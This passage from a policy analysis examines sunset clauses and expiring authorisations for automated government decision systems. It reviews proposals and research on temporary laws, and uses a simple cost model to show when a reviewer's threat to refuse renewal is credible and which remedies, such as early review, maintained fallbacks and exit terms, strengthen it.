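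*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that stopped using software that managed its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The firm's accountants then discovered that they no longer fully understood the work. Neither they nor their managers had noticed while the software was running, because the reports kept coming out. One firm cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that an agency could sincerely tell a reviewer that its staff were ready to take over and be wrong. A reviewer would learn more by asking those staff to decide a few hundred real cases without the software, well before the permission runs out.

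## Proposals for expiring authorisations, and when the threat of refusal is credible

Several authors have proposed expiry dates, or something close to them, for automated systems. They mostly discuss when to review a system and what evidence to collect, and say much less about what a reviewer should do once stopping the system has become expensive. Simple arithmetic shows how that cost can leave the operator with little reason to fear an expiry date, and which remedies might help.

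### A date for evaluation

The Dutch government's scientific advisory council, the WRR, proposed a sunset clause of three to five years for large data-processing projects in *Big Data and Security Policies* (2017). The proposal covered the police, intelligence services, inspectorates, the tax authority and partnerships against crime and fraud. The council wanted an end date because governments often continue big IT projects that it would be better to end. It considered three to five years long enough for a project to prove its worth and short enough for someone to intervene early.

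An evaluator would ask whether the project is still needed, whether it achieved its original goals, and whether its benefits justify its costs and its intrusion on people's rights. A project that achieved little or nothing would stop, and one with limited results would need a plan for changing it. An oversight authority would receive a detailed confidential report and then report publicly to parliament.

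The WRR doesn't specify who carries out the evaluation, who orders a failed project to stop, or what happens if the evaluation is late. Much also depends on how specific the goals are. For example, a tax office that promises to "improve fraud detection" can almost always say that it has, whereas a reviewer can check a promise to raise the number of confirmed frauds from 40 to 60 in every 1,000 investigations.

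*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, proposes a weaker form of the Dutch idea. After, say, three years, a public body would evaluate a system that makes decisions about people, and would consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great. Although the proposal is called a "sunset clause", it is a scheduled reassessment, because use would continue unless someone decided to end it.

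The proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify an evaluator or a test. Elsewhere in the study, Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that equality bodies, the national agencies that work against discrimination, could require public bodies to check regularly whether their systems discriminate. These checks would produce evidence that an operator might prefer not to collect, but someone would still need the power to act on it.

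### Aviation's rule for tools that change

An authorisation with a fixed expiry date lapses whether or not anything has changed. Aviation instead has a rule based on changes for the software tools that engineers use to build and test flight software. Under the DO-330 standard, a company that has qualified a tool once may be able to rely on it again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes this standard as a model for AI.

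| What has changed since the tool qualified | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| Only the conditions of use | Prove that the new conditions are equivalent |
| The tool itself | Analyse the effects and requalify the parts they touch |

The company bears the burden of proof, and the qualification lapses if the company can't meet it. The work a change requires depends on whether it affects the link between the tool's output and the safety objective it serves, so a small change can require more work than a large one.

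Under DO-330, an unchanged tool in unchanged conditions stays qualified. Zietsman would end an approval after a set time, or earlier if one of its assumptions stops being true. Zietsman's example is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers can show that its neural network matches a table of correct manoeuvres, but the table assumes perfect sensors, so the proof no longer holds if they are imperfect.

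A benefits tool also relies on assumptions, perhaps that most applicants have a single employer. If casual work spread enough to make that untrue, the tool's approval would lapse even if nobody had changed the code. However, someone would have to keep checking the assumption. Zietsman describes this trigger as less developed than the other two.

Zietsman would apply these limits to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its standing instructions or an agency's policy on using it, rather than to the system itself, because AI behavior doesn't follow from written requirements as predictably as ordinary code does. None of the 34 such documents in Zietsman's sample stated when it would stop being valid. Zietsman designed the scoring method, which AI models then applied, and acknowledges that this is circular, but checking whether a document contains an end date takes little judgment.

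The operator would have to justify keeping a document in force, but the proposal doesn't name an outside reviewer. It also leaves open whether the system must stop while its document is out of date. If the system can keep running, expiry only obliges the operator to update the document.

### A licence that computers can check

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that permits one system to do one job in one jurisdiction until an expiry date. An authority could revoke it earlier, for example after a serious incident or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. Hospitals, regulators and insurers could check electronically whether the certificate was still valid.

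A system would get a score from 0 to 100 for each of risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. For high-risk uses, it would normally have to reach the threshold on all five. If the threshold is 70, a system that scores 90, 85, 88, 62 and 91 fails because of its 62 for human control. Where people's safety is at stake, the bottom of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold, so a score of 74, give or take 6, would fail.

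The evidence would include test results, monitoring plans and legal declarations, stored so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. Regulators would set the thresholds, but Saparning doesn't settle who would do the scoring or how to turn something like discrimination into a number. The direction of the scale is also unclear, because Saparning defines risk as expected harm, yet a higher score counts as a pass.

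The proposal also sets no length for the term and doesn't discuss the consequences of shutting a system down. A system that drifted out of compliance would automatically lose its legal permission to run. That would be reasonable for a scheduling tool with a paper backup, but applying the same rule to Horizon could have closed every British post office.

### Research on temporary laws

Legal scholars have studied expiry dates mainly in legislation. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and argues that supporters understate the drawbacks.

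Kysar's doubt also applies to software, because an expiry date doesn't produce data by itself. France's camera trial produced useful figures because Parliament had also required an evaluation. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, identify another drawback, having to switch twice. For example, an agency that trains its staff to use software for a three-year trial may have to retrain them when the permission ends.

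Experimental laws require more evidence than an ordinary sunset clause does. A legislature lets part of a country follow different rules for a fixed time, and officials evaluate the results before anyone decides whether to apply the rules everywhere. According to *Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordas, 2021), a sound experiment needs clear objectives, a representative sample and a period long enough for the effects to appear.

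Practice often falls short of this. France's Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reported in 2019 that some experiments had contradictory objectives or badly chosen samples, and that officials had generalised the results of others before anyone evaluated them. Even after a good experiment, the legislature usually has to decide how much weight the results deserve.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired, contrary to a common assumption. Temporary laws grew from about 3 percent of the laws passed by Israel's first parliament to about 15 percent in its nineteenth. But he found little support in how these laws were used for the theory linking them to better regulation. Many may have expired because the problem they dealt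 with had passed, and letting such a law lapse is much easier than stopping a service people still use.

Experiments suggest that people are more likely to support a measure once it exists. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about letting interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59.2 percent approved it. When it was already in place, 74.8 percent wanted to continue it, although nobody had told them whether it worked. It made no significant difference whether the policy had existed for six months or five years.

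Some respondents may have assumed that the policy had worked, since someone was proposing to extend it. The respondents were also members of the public judging a single policy, so a professional reviewer might behave differently. But the result suggests that a system can gain support merely by being in use, before anyone depends on it.

An expiry date may also help a controversial system win initial approval. In another experiment, Motsenok and colleagues let 395 people choose between rejecting the policy, approving it permanently and approving it for a limited time. The temporary options drew 43.8 percent of respondents and permanent approval drew 17.5 percent. But when respondents saw only one length of time, a temporary policy was no more popular than a permanent one.

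American evidence is mixed too. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses and health coverage. Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but had no such effect on conservatives considering liberal ones. If legislators respond the same way, opponents of a risk score may accept it because it will expire, then find that its supporters make no similar concession at renewal.

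### When refusal pays

Suppose a system does net harm worth *h* a year compared with the alternative that would replace it. This figure counts its extra mistakes and costs, minus anything it does better. The next term lasts *T* years, and stopping the system costs *W* once. A reviewer who looks only at the next term refuses when

*h* × *T* > *W*

The sums of money from here on are invented. If *h* is 4 million and the term is 5 years, renewal does 20 million of harm. Early on, stopping costs 6 million, so refusal saves 14 million. A few years later, the agency has let its experienced staff go and connected other systems to the software, and the cost of stopping, *W*, has grown to 35 million. Refusal now costs 15 million more than renewal, so the same reviewer renews the software even though it is as harmful as before.

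An operator who expects this has little to fear from the expiry date. Ending permission by default doesn't help much, because the reviewer would rather rush a renewal than pay 35 million. The threat of refusal is credible only if the reviewer would be better off refusing or is legally required to refuse.

The burden of proof matters because reviewers rarely know *h*. If the burden is on critics and nobody has collected the data, the reviewer treats *h* as zero and renews, however easy it would be to stop. But when *W* is very large, even a strict burden on the operator may not make the threat of refusal credible.

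Some harms don't belong in this calculation. A legislature can decide that nobody should stay in prison because of a known software error, whatever it costs to prevent it. The model is more useful for harms that people weigh against cost, such as slower payments or a moderate rise in wrong decisions that officials can later correct.

### Looking beyond the next term

Suppose the agency would otherwise keep the system for 15 years. A reviewer who counts all 15 years compares 60 million of harm with a stopping cost of 35 million, and refuses. A short-sighted reviewer, who counts only the next five years, compares 20 million of harm with the same stopping cost at each of three renewals, and renews every time. The public then suffers 60 million of harm so that the agency can avoid a cost of 35 million.

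Counting harm in later years doesn't always lead to refusal. If the reviewer discounts future harm by 5 percent a year, 15 years of it is worth about 42 million today, which exceeds 35 million, so the reviewer refuses. At 8 percent it is worth about 34 million, slightly less than 35 million, so the reviewer renews.

Reviewers have reasons to be short-sighted. If payments stop next month, everyone will know who refused renewal, but the harm from renewing falls on scattered people over many years. Shorter terms can make this worse, because a reviewer who considers only the next term will count less of that harm.

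| Length of term | Harm during the term | If stopping costs 6 million | If stopping costs 35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 million | Renew | Renew |
| 3 years | 12 million | Refuse | Renew |
| 5 years | 20 million | Refuse | Renew |
| 10 years | 40 million | Refuse | Refuse |

With yearly renewals, the reviewer keeps the system even when stopping it costs only 6 million, because one more year does only 4 million of harm. After 15 such renewals, the harm has reached 60 million. The Post Office repeatedly extended Horizon on much the same reasoning.

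Very long terms are a poor solution, because the system would run for ten years before anyone could refuse, and *W* would probably grow in the meantime. A better rule would keep frequent reviews but require the reviewer to count harm over the system's likely remaining life. The operator will probably say a replacement is only a year away. The reviewer can test this by checking whether earlier promises of a replacement were kept.

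### How an operator benefits from dependence

Suppose that at a five-year renewal, stopping the system would cost 12 million (*W*) and renewing it would do 20 million of harm. As things stand, the reviewer will refuse. The operator could spend 3 million improving the system until it does less than 2.4 million of harm a year. Or it could spend 1 million connecting the system to payments and appointments, which would raise *W* to 22 million. The second option secures renewal for 2 million less, without improving the system.

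An agency can raise *W* simply by trying to run efficiently, without any planning by the operator. Underhill and Ayres also note that parties who come to rely on a new law are likely to join the effort to renew it.

A legislature could tell reviewers to ignore any part of *W* that the operator created without permission. This would remove the reward for making a system hard to stop. But claimants would still miss their payments if the reviewer stopped the system, whoever was at fault. Making the operator pay for the extra withdrawal cost would be fairer, though taxpayers would cover it if the operator is a public agency.

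### What a reviewer can win without refusing

When stopping a whole system would cost too much, a reviewer may still be able to stop part of it. Suppose a fraud flag causes 3 million of the 4 million in yearly harm. If switching it off costs 5 million but prevents 15 million of harm over five years, the reviewer should refuse permission for the flag and renew the rest. This works only if the vendor can separate the flag from the other functions, which the reviewer should check before the first approval.

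An operator may also accept conditions because it can't be sure of renewal. Suppose refusal would cost it 30 million, and it thinks the chance of refusal is 10 percent. Its expected loss is 3 million, so it will accept a condition that costs 2 million. If the condition cuts the yearly harm from 4 million to 2.5 million, it prevents 7.5 million of harm over the term.

Once the operator thinks the chance of refusal is below about 7 percent, it will no longer accept that condition unless the reviewer can enforce it another way. Conditions therefore remain possible for longer than refusal, but become harder to obtain as the threat weakens. A power to fine the operator or limit the system's use would help, because the reviewer could exercise it without incurring *W*.

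American sunset reviews already work partly as negotiations. A 2015 Mercatus Center study concluded that the reviews mainly give state legislatures an effective way to bargain with agencies, which increases legislatures' influence over agencies' agendas. Congress likewise changed Section 702 when it renewed the law in 2018 and 2024, even though officials considered the program nearly indispensable.

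### Reviewing before the system spreads

The most direct remedy is to hold the first full review while *W* is still small. In the example, a reviewer who decides when stopping costs 6 million can refuse, and the operator knows it. The law would have to prevent wider use until the evaluation was published and the reviewer had decided. Otherwise, the agency could expand the system during the trial, and *W* would be much higher by the time of the review.

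The drawback of holding back the new system's general use is that it delays the savings. If the system would save 3 million a year compared with the old method, a one-year delay could cost up to 3 million.

The strongest objection is that an early review may have too little evidence. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 10 of 1,000 applicants and the software wrongly refuses 20 of another 1,000. The software's error rate is twice as high, but with a gap of only ten cases, reviewers can't rule out chance with much confidence. Some harms also take years to appear. Ranchordas gives the example of indirect discrimination by sophisticated AI, which may take longer to show up in an experiment than open discrimination that prompts immediate complaints.

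An agency can partly meet this objection by introducing the software in randomly chosen offices and keeping the old method in the others. The comparison then provides better evidence, and the offices using the old method remain a working fallback. But people with similar cases would get different treatment, which can be hard to justify. In a 2008 case before the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Maduro accepted such differences in experimental laws if they were temporary and followed objective criteria. That reasoning would not support leaving some offices without a clearly better system for years.

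### Keeping a fallback in use

A maintained fallback lowers *W* directly. Suppose an agency spends 500,000 a year, or 2.5 million over five years, on caseworkers who can take over. If this reduces *W* from 35 million to 15 million, even the short-sighted reviewer will refuse a system that does 20 million of harm. A fallback can also raise *h*, because a system's net harm is greater when the alternative is better.

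The caseworkers need practice because they can lose skills without noticing. The agency could, for example, give them a random 2 percent of real cases each month and hide the software's result until they have decided. This would also let the reviewer continually compare the software with people. If the caseworkers made more mistakes than the software, the agency would learn that before it had to rely on them.

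However, the agency bought the software to save on these staff. Managers under pressure will cut people who seem to duplicate the software's work. The saving will appear in this year's budget, but the higher *W* won't matter until the next renewal. A reviewer could make the fallback a condition of permission and test it without warning. The expense is easier to defend where the agency also needs these staff for outages and appeals.

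### Exit terms in contracts

An agency can also limit *W* before signing a contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, recommends that a city's contract set a schedule for re-commissioning the system and prices for updates, audits and retraining. The contract should also state when the city may pause the system or return to an earlier version, and how it will shut the system down and retire the data. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) adds independent audit rights, access to documentation for each version, and new authorisation if the system's scope changes.

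These clauses would help a reviewer, but cities would still have to choose the dates and triggers. Cities should also require the vendor to hand over readable records before deleting its own copies.

Vendors will charge for such rights. Suppose the terms add 1 million to the price and lower *W* from 35 million to 27 million. The saving is worthwhile if the agency ever leaves, but refusing a five-year renewal would still cost more than the 20 million of harm it would prevent. The strongest objection to relying on these terms is that a contract can secure data and code but can't replace trained staff. A small agency may also lack the bargaining power to get good terms, or the money to enforce them.

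### Stopping in stages and planning a replacement

Suppose stopping at once would cost 35 million, but a two-year withdrawal would cost 12 million because the agency could hire staff and move files gradually. The system would cause its usual 4 million of harm in the first year and 2 million in the second, when the agency would use it for half as many cases. The total would be 18 million, which is less than the 20 million of harm from a five-year renewal, so a reviewer could justify a staged withdrawal even if an immediate stop would be too expensive.

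Under this remedy, people whose cases come up during those two years remain subject to a system that the reviewer has already found harmful, so the agency should move those at greatest risk off it first. Each stage also creates another deadline that the agency can ask to postpone. Fixing the stages in the original decision would help, especially if use of the system fell automatically on each date, but the body that set the dates could usually change them.

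A substitution plan would start this work before anyone refused renewal. The operator would set out how it could move to an alternative and by when, as under Europe's rules for hazardous chemicals. For software, the plan could include a working export of the records after one year and a trial of a second supplier's system after two. Both steps would lower *W* before the next renewal. They would take staff time and probably require a second contract, even if the agency kept the original system.

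The main weakness is that the operator writes the plan and, as with Europe's test of alternatives for chemicals, may benefit if no substitute works. The reviewer could ask a competitor to check the plan, or shorten the next term if the operator missed a milestone. But a shorter term would make refusal less likely if the reviewer considered only that term, so the law should also require a comparison over the system's remaining life.

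### Giving the decision to someone else

An agency that reviews its own system may misjudge both sides of the calculation. Suppose its director pays all of *W* from the agency's budget but notices only a quarter of the harm, because most people who are harmed never complain. If stopping costs 6 million and the full harm is 20 million, the director sees only 5 million of harm and renews, while an outside body that counts all of it would refuse.

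Once *W* has reached 35 million, an outside body with the same five-year horizon also renews. An independent body corrects a biased estimate of the costs but doesn't reduce them. It also costs money, because it needs staff who understand both the software and the service, and those staff need access to confidential records.

The strongest objection is that outsiders don't have to run the service after they refuse renewal. They may underestimate how long it takes to train staff, and claimants could wait months for payments. Dividing the work might help, with an expert body estimating *h* and *W* in public and an elected body making the decision. Under the WRR's similar proposal, an oversight authority would see the detailed evidence before parliament received a public report.

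Saparning would rely heavily on insurers, who could refuse to cover systems without a valid certificate. Insurers have money at stake and can act faster than a legislature. But they care mainly about harm that leads to successful claims, and a person who doesn't know that software reduced their benefits is unlikely to sue. Many public bodies also carry their own risks instead of buying insurance, so the threat would have little effect on them.

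Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary measure than to approve it. In their experiment, support was 15.6 percentage points higher for the existing policy. Raising the required majority from 50 to about 66 percent would offset that gap if legislators behaved like the respondents. But just over a third of the members could then end a system that worked well, or threaten to do so to win an unrelated concession.
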